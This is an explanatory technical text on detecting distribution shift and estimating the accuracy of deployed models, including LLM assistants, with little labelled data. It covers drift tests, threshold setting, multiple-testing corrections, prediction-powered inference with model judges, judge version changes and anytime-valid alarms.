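If old and new queries come from the same distribution, queries from different groups are about as similar as queries from the same group, and the result is close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.50 within the old queries, 0.54 within the new ones and 0.48 between the groups. The result is 0.50 + 0.54 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.08. To judge whether 0.08 is large, the team mixes the two samples, splits them at random into groups of the original sizes and recalculates the result, perhaps 1,000 times. If ten of the 1,000 random splits give 0.08 or more, the p-value is about 1%.

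This procedure can in principle find any kind of difference in the embeddings, given enough data and a suitable kernel. It compares every query with every other, so doubling the samples roughly quadruples the work. The kernel's width determines how close two queries must be to count as similar, and a poor choice can make the test nearly useless. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, added 5 to 20 years to people's ages in a census dataset with 14 features. With default kernel settings, maximum mean discrepancy almost never detected the change, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected it on up to 90% of days.

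Another option is to train a classifier to tell old queries from new ones. The team trains it on half of each sample and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, it can do no better than guessing. A classifier given only each query's category, with equal numbers of queries from the assistant's evaluation mix and live mix, could be right at most 62.5% of the time. One given the full text might do better if the wording had also changed. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) point out in *Failing Loudly* that the team can also read the examples the classifier most confidently labels as new. For the assistant, these might all be questions about a product launched last month. However, the classifier needs enough data to learn from, and the team has to train a new one for each comparison.

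Newer tests rely on nearest neighbours. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) pools the two samples and counts how many reference points have another reference point as their nearest neighbour. If the samples are equal in size and well mixed, about half of the reference points will. The expected count and its variance have exact formulas, so large samples should not need thousands of random divisions. The test also allows for samples of very different sizes, which is useful because a reference is often much larger than one day's sample. Zakharov and colleagues tested it on synthetic data and on detecting machine-written text and false statements by language models, so its value for monitoring traffic is still unproven.

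### Setting the window and the threshold

A short window reveals a sudden change sooner but contains more noise. If 5% of queries belong to "other", the standard error of that share is about 1.5 percentage points with 200 queries and 0.5 points with 1,900. A long window dilutes recent events. A topic that suddenly makes up 7% of queries on a Sunday makes up only 1% of queries in the week ending that day, assuming equal traffic each day. The support company could reasonably use a full week to detect slow changes, since that covers the weekly cycle, and a single day to detect faults. Checking more often also makes false alarms more likely, which requires a separate correction.

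The number of records can overstate the amount of evidence. Ten queries from one long conversation probably concern the same problem, but most tests treat them as ten independent observations. The team can avoid this error by drawing one query from each conversation, or by keeping whole conversations together when it divides the data at random.

Many banks interpret the stability index using a rule of thumb that du Pisanie and colleagues trace to Lewis's 1994 textbook on credit scoring. A value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. The assistant's 0.36 is substantial by this rule. But the rule doesn't account for sample size or the number of categories, both of which affect how large the index becomes by chance.

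A team can instead find the threshold by simulation:

1. Draw a random sample of the planned size from the reference proportions.
2. Calculate the index between that sample and the reference.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times.
4. Take the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

For the assistant's four categories, this gives a threshold of about 0.04 with 200 queries and 0.004 with 1,900. With ten equally common categories and only 50 queries, the index averages about 0.18 by chance alone.

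This probably explains much of what Singh found when he simulated 30 days of monitoring with no real change in the data. He divided each feature's values into ten groups and used an alarm threshold of 0.2. The stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100 and on about 12 with 150. With 200 records it did so on fewer than two days, and with 300 or more it raised almost no alarms. The support company's 1,900 records a day would be plenty overall, but a small customer group with 50 queries a day would produce daily alarms under the same settings.

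### When large samples make trivial changes significant

With enough data, a test will detect changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose reference sample is 50% men and whose later sample of 100,000 customers is 50.5% men. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so by the usual standards the population has changed, but few bankers would rebuild a model because of a difference of half a percentage point.

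The support assistant, which receives 100,000 queries a day, would have the same problem. If half a percentage point of its traffic moved from billing to technical questions, a test on all queries would probably find the change statistically significant. But accuracy would fall by only 0.05 points, or 50 more wrong answers a day on top of the 10,000 expected from the test score.

Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest measuring the size of the change instead. One of their measures divides the change in each category's share by the standard deviation of a single observation, then takes a weighted average over the categories. The result is 0.01 in the bank example, well below the 0.1 they recommend treating as practically significant, and 0.32 for the assistant's two mixes. A simpler measure, which is easy to explain to people without statistical training, adds up the smaller of the two shares in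 each category. By this measure, the assistant's mixes overlap by 30 + 30 + 10 + 5 = 75%.

One of DataEval's detectors treats each batch as containing at most 75 examples, however large it is, so the average has to move by roughly 0.2 standard deviations before the detector raises an alarm. This is crude, but it prevents the detector from becoming more sensitive just because the product has more users.

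A test on a whole batch can miss rare failures even when the sample is large. A fault that affects 50 of the assistant's 100,000 daily queries changes the overall distribution by only 0.05%. DataEval therefore separates tests on whole batches from scores for individual inputs, such as the distance between a query's embedding and its nearest neighbours in the reference. A team can read the few highest-scoring queries each day even when the batch looks normal.

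### When many features multiply false alarms

If a team tests K independent features at the 5% level and none of them has changed, the probability of at least one alarm is:

1 − 0.95^K

If the inputs haven't changed and each feature is tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 51% with 14 features and would be 66% with the 21 descriptors that Microsoft's ProxyDrift records. Testing each number in a 768-number embedding would produce about 38 false positives on average.

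The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the probability of any false result at or below 5% when testing K features, the team calls a feature changed only if its p-value is below 0.05 / K. The 5% limit holds even if the features are related, but the stricter threshold makes each test less sensitive. For 768 features, the threshold is 0.000065. With 1,000 queries in each sample, the gap needed for a significant Kolmogorov–Smirnov result rises from about 0.06 to 0.10.

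A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of flagged features that have not changed. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × its rank / K, and flags that feature and all those before it. Suppose three of 21 descriptors have p-values of 0.001, 0.004 and 0.006, and the rest are above 0.05. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.0024, so only the first is flagged. The less strict method's thresholds for the first three ranks are 0.0024, 0.0048 and 0.0071, so all three are flagged. DataEval recommends Bonferroni where a change in any single feature would lead to action, and the false discovery rate where the team wants to know which features changed.

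Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms, but for each of the three tests he applied it to, his tables show the same number of alarms with and without the correction at every sample size. The argument for using it is therefore mathematical.

### What the image experiments found

Much current practice follows *Failing Loudly*, in which Rabanser and colleagues compared ways of representing data before testing it for shift. They used small image classifiers trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They altered the test images in known ways and recorded how often each method detected the change from samples of 10 to 10,000 images. The alterations included random noise, rotation and zoom, the removal of images from one class, and tiny changes meant to fool the classifier. Depending on the experiment,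 a change affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images it could apply to.

The table shows how often four of the methods detected a shift, averaged over all the alterations.

| What the test compared | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's probabilities for every class | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| The classifier's single most likely class | 22% | 46% | 57% |
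| Accuracy of a classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The original classifier's probabilities worked best overall. They summarise an image using the features the classifier learned, so there are far fewer numbers to test than pixels. Keeping only the most likely class lost much of this advantage. The support company might likewise benefit from storing its labeller's probability for every category as well as the winning label.

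With the best representation, the test detected large shifts more than half the time with 20 images, medium shifts with about 500, and small ones with about 10,000. Removing images from one class, the change most like a shift in the assistant's query mix, was among the hardest to detect, with a detection rate of 7% at 200 images and 40% at 1,000. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised to find that testing each dimension separately with a Bonferroni correction worked about as well as maximum mean discrepancy.

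Some of the detected shifts did no harm. In one experiment, the reference photographs showed objects from one range of angles and the new photographs showed them from the opposite range. The test found a clear difference, but the classifier remained just as accurate. The test even found a difference between MNIST's original training and test images, which thousands of researchers had treated as a random split. This was partly because the sixes in the training images lean slightly to the right.

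These experiments don't show how well the methods work on conversations. The images came in independent batches, and Rabanser and colleagues left language data and time-correlated data to future work.

### Measuring shift in real prompts

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied language models directly. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a set of conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI models in return for sharing their data. After removing duplicate prompts and keeping only those classified as English, they had 479,000 opening prompts and responses from April 2023 to May 2024.

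The researchers divided this collection by time, user group and place. They cut it into 12 consecutive periods of equal size, which they call months. They sorted users into eight groups by how early they started and how often they sent prompts. They chose nine places, including California, Paris and Tokyo. Pairing the training data from one part with test prompts from another gave 192 settings: 64 across time, 56 across user groups and 72 across places.

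Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three small models on each of 27 training sets, for a total of 81 models. For comparison, they also trained an "oracle" model for every setting on data from the same part of the collection as the test prompts. Both models answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer to each or declared a tie.

They measured the shift with several statistics, and MAUVE separated the settings most clearly. MAUVE converts prompts to embeddings, groups the embeddings into clusters and compares the proportion of each sample's prompts in each cluster. The Jensen–Shannon distance compares each sample with an equal mixture of both, whereas MAUVE uses a range of mixtures, from nearly all old data to nearly all new, and summarises the resulting curve as a number between 0 and 1. A higher MAUVE value means that the samples are more alike, whereas a higher value on the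 earlier measures means that they differ more.

| Comparison | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random splits | 0.96 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Across time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Across user groups | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Across places | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise these results as an average loss of 73%. This is the share of comparisons that a model lost to the one trained on the new data, not a fall in accuracy. In any comparison, both answers might have been acceptable, or both wrong. Across time, the older model was at a modest disadvantage. It lost 54% of the comparisons that produced a winner, whereas two equally good models would each lose half.

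The size of a shift did not predict how much harm it did. User groups differed less from each other than time periods did, as measured by MAUVE, yet the loss rate across user groups was about twice as high. The study's design explains some of this contrast, because the oracle for a later month also trained on the earlier months and so had much in common with the model it was compared with. The oracles for user groups and places trained only on data from their own group or place, which makes those two kinds of shift easier to compare. Their MAUVE scores are far apart, at 0.61 and 0.05, but their loss rates are almost the same.

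MAUVE was still useful for comparing shifts of the same kind. Measured shifts and loss rates both tended to be higher when the gap between training and test months was longer. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar for two places, with a MAUVE score of 0.54, and the model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California's instead of the usual 88%. A monitoring team could therefore reasonably use such a score to compare one month with another, but it should not apply a single threshold to months, regions and customer groups alike.

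The very high loss rates may not carry over to other systems. Seegmiller and Preum observed that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes. Removing exact duplicates would leave these variants, so some oracles may have trained on close copies of their test prompts. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat over-represents expert users and is a poor guide to how ordinary people use AI. The fine-tuned models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters and trained on at most 10,000 examples each. A large general-purpose model with a good prompt would probably be less sensitive to whose questions it had learned from.

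### When the answers change and the inputs don't

No choice of window, representation or test will reliably reveal concept shift. The support assistant's live mix was the same before and after the change in cancellation policy, so the Jensen–Shannon distance from the evaluation set stayed at 0.25 and the stability index at 0.36. A comparison with the previous month would have shown no change.

A new policy sometimes affects the inputs, since customers may ask what has changed or complain about a refund that never arrived. But these messages may come weeks after the first wrong answer. To catch the error directly, someone has to check a sample of the assistant's cancellation replies against the new policy.

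## Estimating performance when few correct answers are available

To decide whether to repair its assistant, the support company needs to know how many answers are wrong. A test on the inputs can't measure this, because the new cancellation policy made answers wrong without changing the inputs.

A real shift can also do little harm, as happened during the COVID-19 pandemic, when a new disease began to appear in chest X-rays. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore and colleagues (2024) found that drift detectors could detect the change in the images while the classifier's performance stayed about the same. A hospital that retrained its model after every such alarm would have replaced one that still worked.

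In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note that engineers commonly track shifts in the data, although these shifts correlate only weakly with lost performance. A failed database join that blanks out a whole group of columns may barely affect performance, while a short delay in updating one other column can seriously reduce it.

Engineers rely on such signals because labels are hard to get. A bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the customer disputes it, or that a loan has failed until months after granting it. Some labels never arrive: the bank can't observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a customer who gets a wrong answer about a refund may give up without reporting it. The support company can pay people to check replies against its policies, but at five minutes each, 400 replies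 take about 33 hours.

Hospitals sometimes use substitute measures that are available sooner than the real outcome. Dolin and colleagues mention billing codes, laboratory results, and readmission within 30 days instead of 90. These substitutes can also become less accurate over time, so they need occasional checks against real outcomes.

### Testing for harm instead of change

Dolin and colleagues argue that health care should treat a change in the data and a loss of performance as two separate statistical tests. Let M be a performance measure such as accuracy, and τ the largest fall the hospital will tolerate. The second test compares these hypotheses:

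no harmful fall: M_before − M_now ≤ τ

harmful fall: M_before − M_now > τ

Including the tolerance τ in the hypothesis keeps large samples from making trivial changes statistically significant. If accuracy has fallen by half a point and τ is three points, collecting more labels makes a false alarm less likely. A hospital can also test whether accuracy has dropped below a fixed minimum, which may be closer to what a regulator wants to know.

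They favor formal tests because clinicians now check performance manually and sporadically, so patients may come to harm before anyone notices a decline. A test with a stated error rate also leaves a record that a regulator can examine. The main alternative they consider is a model that keeps learning from new data. It adapts quickly, but it needs frequent labels, and its constant changes make it hard to tell which version made a particular error.

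They propose testing for a shift first and testing performance only if one appears. This saves labels when the inputs change, but it doesn't help with a change in policy, since their test for concept shift needs labels too. They limit their argument to predictive models and leave language models to later work. The performance test should still work for the support assistant, because it only requires someone to mark each sampled reply as right or wrong.

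### Estimating accuracy without new labels

Several methods try to estimate current accuracy from old labelled examples, new unlabelled inputs and the model's outputs on both. The simplest is to average the model's confidence on the new inputs, because a well-calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy. Engineers usually calibrate the model first by rescaling its scores on the old examples until they match how often it was right. Suppose the support assistant did supply a score for each answer, and the average score for each type of query matched its accuracy on the evaluation set. The scores would average 0.855 over the live mix, which is the correct accuracy before the policy change.

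This only works if the calibration still holds on the new inputs. Deep networks tend to be overconfident. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li and Kamnitsas, 2026) points out that unbalanced classes often make the problem worse, and proposes calibrating each class separately.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed using a threshold instead of an average:

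1. Give every old labelled example a confidence score, such as the probability of the model's most likely answer.
2. Find the threshold t at which the share of old examples scoring below t equals the model's error rate on them.
3. Estimate the new error rate as the share of new examples that score below t.

If the assistant got 100 of 1,000 evaluation questions wrong, the threshold would be the score that exactly 100 of the questions fall below, perhaps 0.62. If 145 of 1,000 live queries then scored below 0.62, the estimated accuracy would be 85.5%. The estimate is correct if the number of queries below the threshold equals the number of errors, even if they aren't the same queries. The method therefore tolerates poor calibration, but it assumes that a threshold that matches the number of errors on the evaluation questions will also match it on live queries.

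A third method estimates the error rate from disagreement between models. Engineers train two copies of a model on the same data with different random starting points, then measure the share of new inputs on which the copies disagree. This share approximates the error rate when the copies are jointly well calibrated, because one copy's answer then differs from the other's about as often as it differs from the right answer. If both copies make the same mistake, they agree and the method misses it.

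Garg and colleagues compared these methods on image and text classifiers. The table shows the gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after calibration on the old data.

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, collected again | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet photographs, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
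| Living things, same subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

The threshold was the most accurate method in every row, but its error was much larger when the new data contained subgroups absent from training. The support assistant's "other" category may have this problem.

### Looking for the worst case

Disagreement between models can also give an upper limit on the error rate. In 2023, Rosenfeld and Garg proposed training a second model, called a critic, to agree with the deployed model on old data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. *ODD* (2025) defines the "disagreement discrepancy" as the disagreement on new data minus the disagreement on old data. The deployed model's error rate on new data should be no higher than its error rate on old data plus this discrepancy and an allowance for sampling error.

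The limit is valid only if the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true answers. If the critic is too simple to represent the way the deployed model now fails, the limit will be too low. In practice, training optimises a substitute for the disagreement count, and according to *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), a badly chosen substitute may also produce a critic that isn't the worst case.

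*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) raises alarms based on how much a set of alternative models disagree with the deployed one. The method records this disagreement before release. After release, it raises an alarm only when the disagreement exceeds all but a chosen fraction α of the recorded values, which limits the false alarm rate to α when the shift does no harm.

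All of these methods use models trained on much the same data as the deployed model, so they may share its biases. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds an outside general-purpose model. The method blends that model's predictions with the deployed model's, giving more weight to whichever is more confident, and measures how well the deployed model agrees with the blend. This improved the estimates across a range of datasets. For the support assistant, an outside model might well catch a confused technical answer, but it wouldn't have the information that the company had stopped giving partial refunds.

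### How the estimates do on language models

Most of this work concerns classifiers, which give one score per answer. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) tested whether the probabilities of individual tokens could be used to estimate the performance of language models. At each step of an answer, they measured the model's uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens. They then calculated a few statistics of each answer's entropies, such as the maximum and the mean, and trained a small classifier to use them to predict whether the answer was right.

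The experiments covered ten mathematics and science benchmarks and nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. The methods were trained on some benchmarks and used to estimate accuracy on the others. Garg's threshold, applied to the maximum entropy, had a median error of 8 points. When trained on an easy benchmark combined with a hard one, the small classifier had an average error of 3 to 15 points, depending on the model. Training on a single benchmark was much worse, with median errors of 20 to 27 points.

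These errors are large compared with the changes a monitoring team usually needs to detect. An estimator that was always 8 points too high could still show the support assistant's 4.5-point drop from the change in mix, but its error may not stay constant as the queries change.

The method worked less well on open-ended conversations. GPT-5.4-Mini, acting as a judge, scored the nine models' answers to real user prompts in 11 categories. For four models, the entropy-based estimates tracked the judge's category scores, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.91. For the other five, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.54, and none was statistically significant. Good results on mathematics did not predict good results on conversations. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also warn that a new prompt or temperature setting can change the entropies without changing the quality of the answers. The support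 company would therefore have to test the method on labeled answers from its own model to its own queries before relying on it.

### Why inputs alone cannot reveal the policy change

The main limit is that no single method, however good, can work for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues proved that, without restrictions on the kind of model, one can determine accuracy on new data only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together fix P(y|x), the probability of each answer given the input.

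The flu example from earlier shows how much the estimate depends on the assumption. In summer 5% of patients have flu and 23% have both a fever and a cough. A model that always answers "no flu" is wrong for 5% of patients. Suppose the share with both symptoms then rises to 44%. If this happened because people without symptoms stopped coming to the clinic, the chance of flu given the symptoms hasn't changed, and the model's error rate is 8.4%. If flu has spread, the 44% implies that 40% of patients have it, and the error rate is 40%. The symptoms are equally common in both cases, so telling them apart requires testing a few patients for flu or finding out why attendance changed.

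The same argument applies to the cancellation policy. The new policy didn't change the queries, the assistant's replies or its confidence, so any calculation that uses only these data must return the same result before and after it. A calculation that returns the best result for the old policy, 85.5%, will still return 85.5% under the new one, when the true figure is 82.5%. If the company adjusted it to return 82.5%, it would be wrong whenever the policy hadn't changed. Using two copies of the assistant wouldn't help, since both would promise the old refund. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) also warns that under concept shift a model may remain confident in predictions that have become wrong.

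A wrong assumption about the source of a shift can also make an estimate worse than no estimate. Leest and colleagues showed this with a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. In one scenario, customers really became less active. In another, a simulated fault recorded zero activity for half of them. The study compared three estimates of the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cancellations the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. One of these, reweighting, assumes that the customers changed. Another, matching, pairs new records with old ones and keeps the old outcomes. It assumes that the way the company records its customers changed.

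| Scenario | Error if one assumes no change | Error of reweighting | Error of matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Faulty records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both at once | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method estimated performance well when its assumption was true, but did worse than the old F1 score when it was false. When both changes happened together, the old F1 score was more accurate than either method's estimate. Leest and colleagues therefore use records from the data pipeline, such as whether a join failed, to separate the two sources of change before estimating performance. The support company's equivalent is a log of policy changes, which would show the team that the old cancellation answers no longer apply, but not how many of the assistant's replies are now wrong.

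### Correcting a model judge with a few human labels

A model judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs, can supply the missing information if its instructions include the current policy, and it can grade far more replies than people can. But its raw error count is biased. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If the true accuracy is 50%, the judge's estimate would be 60%. With the same error rates, a 7.5-point drop in the assistant's accuracy, from 90% to 82.5%, would appear as a 4.5-point drop, from 84% to 79.5%.

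Prediction-powered inference corrects the bias with a small number of human labels. The judge grades a large sample, and both people and the judge grade a small one. The difference between them on the small sample shows how far off the judge is:

error rate = judge's rate on the large sample + (people's rate − judge's rate on the small sample)

Suppose the support company's judge finds errors in 13.5% of 20,000 replies. On another 400 replies, drawn at random from the same traffic, people and the judge give these verdicts:

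| | Judge: wrong | Judge: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: wrong | 44 | 24 | 68 |
| People: right | 8 | 324 | 332 |
| Total | 52 | 348 | 400 |

People find errors in 17% of the small sample, and the judge finds errors in 13%. The estimate is 13.5 + (17 − 13) = 17.5%, which equals the true error rate in this invented example.

The method pays off because people and the judge usually agree, so the difference between them varies less from reply to reply than the errors themselves do. People alone flag 6% of the replies and the judge alone flags 2%. The variance of the difference is 0.06 + 0.02 − 0.04² = 0.0784. For the human labels by themselves it is 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.1411. The judge's rate on the large sample adds a little uncertainty of its own:

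standard error = √(0.0784 / 400 + 0.135 × 0.865 / 20,000) = 0.0142

The 95% interval is ±2.8 points (1.96 standard errors), compared with ±3.7 for the 400 labels alone. Without the judge, people would have to label about 700 replies to get the same precision.

The gain in precision matters for the company's decision. The shift in the mix would by itself have produced an error rate of 14.5%. The labels alone give an interval from 13.3% to 20.7%, which includes that rate, so the shift could be the whole explanation. Adding the judge narrows the interval to between 14.7% and 20.3%, which excludes 14.5% by just enough to suggest that something else has gone wrong too.

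As long as the human labels are a random sample of current traffic, the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to build an alarm for continuous checking. But a poor judge widens the interval. If the judge flagged 13% of replies at random, the interval would be about ±5 points, wider than it would be with no judge.

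A refinement called PPI++ prevents this by giving the judge a weight λ. In the form set out by Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*:

error rate = people's rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the small sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the earlier formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the people's. Here it is about 0.75, which gives an estimate of 17.4% with an interval of ±2.7 points.

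Only about 40 of the 400 labelled replies would concern cancellations, too few to measure their error rate well. Li (2026) found in *Who Drifted* that when a monitor of this type pooled all topics, it never detected a mild decline confined to one of them, even when an expensive judge checked 30% of the outputs. Separate monitors for each topic did detect it. The support company should therefore estimate the error rate for cancellations separately, which means labelling more of those replies.

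### When the human labels come from old traffic

The correction depends on fresh labels. Suppose the 400 labels came from before the shift, when the error rate was 10%. In the table above, the judge catches 44 of 68 wrong replies (65%) and wrongly flags 8 of 332 right ones (2.4%). At those rates, it would have flagged 8.6% of the old replies, so the correction would be 1.4 points. Adding that to today's 13.5% gives 14.9%, well below the true 17.5%. The estimate is too low because the judge misses the same share of wrong replies as before, but there are now more of them.

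Lee and colleagues recommend a formula that avoids this error. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests, uses the judge's two rates instead of a fixed difference:

error rate = (judge's rate − false flag rate) / (catch rate − false flag rate)

For the support assistant, the formula gives (0.135 − 0.024) / (0.647 − 0.024) = 17.8%, and would give the same result even if the labelled replies were old. But the interval is wider, at about ±4.0 points with the same 400 labels, which is slightly worse than using the labels without the judge. Lee and colleagues found the same with real data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of seven model judges beat human labels alone there, although one did on another benchmark.

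The formula also assumes that the judge's catch rate and false flag rate stay the same, which may not hold after a policy change. If the judge's instructions still contain the old cancellation policy, it will approve replies that are now wrong. Suppose it caught 80% of errors before the change and catches 65% now. With the old catch rate, the formula returns 14.3%, almost exactly what the change of mix would explain, so the estimate misses the new policy's effect. No correction based on old labels can fix this, for the same reason that the label-free estimates failed.

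Replacing the assistant's model can have a similar effect. The formula's denominator measures the judge's quality, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect grading. For a judge grading biology answers, Fiedler found a value of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. A company that checked its judge on the first model and reused the result for the second could get a badly distorted comparison. In one of Fiedler's tests, the estimates ranked the better model as worse with high confidence.

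### When the judge itself changes

A provider can update the model behind a judge, which changes the error rate on the dashboard even though the assistant is the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested whether newer judges are stricter by having old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. The new Gemma model was somewhat stricter, but the difference was not clear on the full set of proposals.

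The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal and could list its defects, but its scores no longer separated good proposals from bad ones. If a research group had used the judge to select the top 30% of proposals, 59% of its selection would have changed. The average score alone would have made this look like mild leniency. The same model did not collapse when scoring code reviews, so a test on one task is weak evidence about performance on another.

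Zhang and Yang recommend checking about 200 calls before switching judges. If the new judge's scores are all just higher or lower, recalibration is enough. If it ranks the outputs differently, the team has to score the old outputs again. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the team shouldn't use it.

Providers don't always announce such updates. Li proposes mixing a fixed set of old, human-labeled outputs into those the judge scores each day. Changes in customers or in the assistant can't affect these old outputs, so if their scores change, the judge has changed. When the main monitor raises an alarm, the system waits a set time and attributes the alarm to the judge if the fixed outputs also trigger one.

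Li's method identified an unannounced change of judge version in all 60 test runs. After a change to a stricter scoring prompt made the product appear worse, the method correctly attributed the apparent decline to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. The team needs to score the fixed outputs often, or the main alarm may go off long before those outputs show any change. The rule attributes the decline to the judge even when the judge and the product get worse together, so the team still has to recheck the product after repairing the judge.

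Rescoring a fixed set of replies can't reveal that a judge is out of date because the right answers have changed. A judge whose instructions contain the old cancellation policy will keep giving the old replies the same scores. When the company corrects the policy in those instructions, the scores will change and raise an alarm, and somebody will have to relabel the old cancellation replies.

A team needs fresh human labels to catch this kind of failure. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a production system in which several people review about 300 outputs each week. The team compares both the judge and the individual reviewers with the majority verdict. If the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average reviewer, the team tunes it again and reviews the new instructions by hand before using them. This standard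 is sensible because the judge doesn't have to agree with people more than they agree with each other. The sample deliberately over-represents new items, so a team that also wanted to estimate an error rate from it would have to weight the results to account for sampling probability.

With a weekly sample, a change of judge also causes fewer problems for prediction-powered inference, provided the same version grades both the large and the small sample. If the provider updates the judge partway through, the correction measured on the old version doesn't apply to the new one. The human labels are still valid, so the support company only has to run the new judge on the same 400 replies and recalculate the difference.

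## Raising alarms under continuous checking

Suppose the support company labels 100 replies a day and tests every evening, at the 5% level, whether the error rate has risen. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent tests is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. After a few months, the team would probably stop taking the alarms seriously.

Testing all the labels collected so far, instead of one day's, doesn't solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated data with a known average and recalculated an ordinary lower bound on that average as values arrived, up to 1,000. At any one sample size fixed in advance, the bound exceeded the true average no more than about 10% of the time, as intended. But the chance that it had exceeded the average at least once soon passed 10%.

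The team could divide the 5% among its tests, as it would when testing many features. Thirty tests would each run at 0.17%, but a deployed assistant has no set end date, so the number of tests is unknown. The team could instead give the i-th test a share proportional to 1/i², because those shares add up to 5% even over an endless series. The thirtieth test would then run at 0.0034% and miss most real declines. Podkopaev and Ramdas found such corrections too conservative because they don't account for how much data successive tests share.

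### A guarantee for the whole run

An ordinary test limits false alarms at one sample size chosen beforehand. An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs:

P(an alarm at any time, if no harmful shift occurs) ≤ α

With α at 5%, the team can check after every label. It can also label another 200 random replies because yesterday's result looked worrying, a choice that would invalidate an ordinary test.

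Such tests often use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with, say, a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Ordinary 95% intervals each have that chance separately, so the intervals in a confidence sequence have to be wider. As a result, confirming a real decline takes more labels than in a single planned test.

Podkopaev and Ramdas apply this to harmful shift with a simple rule:

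alarm when L > U + τ

- U is an upper bound on the original error rate, calculated once from labelled examples the model was not trained on.
- L is a lower bound on the running error rate, the average since monitoring began. The team recalculates it as labels arrive.
- τ is the tolerance, the largest rise the team will accept.

If U has a 2.5% chance of being too low, and L has a 2.5% chance of ever being too high, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

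Suppose the support assistant got 100 of 1,000 evaluation questions wrong. The usual approximation puts U at about 12%, so with a tolerance of three points the alarm sounds when L passes 15%. Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder bound that ignores how much the errors vary, would put U at 14.3% and the alarm level at 17.3%, barely below the true error rate of 17.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore recommend bounds that adapt to the variance.

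The company has to choose the tolerance before it looks at the data. Each percentage point means 1,000 more wrong answers a day, so a tolerance of three points allows up to 3,000 more. The company can weigh that harm against the cost of investigating and repairing the system. The tolerance should also be wider than the ordinary swing between weekdays and weekends. A relative tolerance makes more sense for rare, serious errors, since a rise from 1% to 3% is only two points but triples the harm. The rule also works with a fixed limit, such as warning when accuracy falls below 80%.

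The rule requires no assumption about the kind of shift, so it can catch a policy change that leaves the inputs unchanged. It needs labels, though they may arrive late, and the measured loss must have a maximum. Scoring each reply as right or wrong meets the second requirement, but measuring the money wrongly refunded would need a cap.

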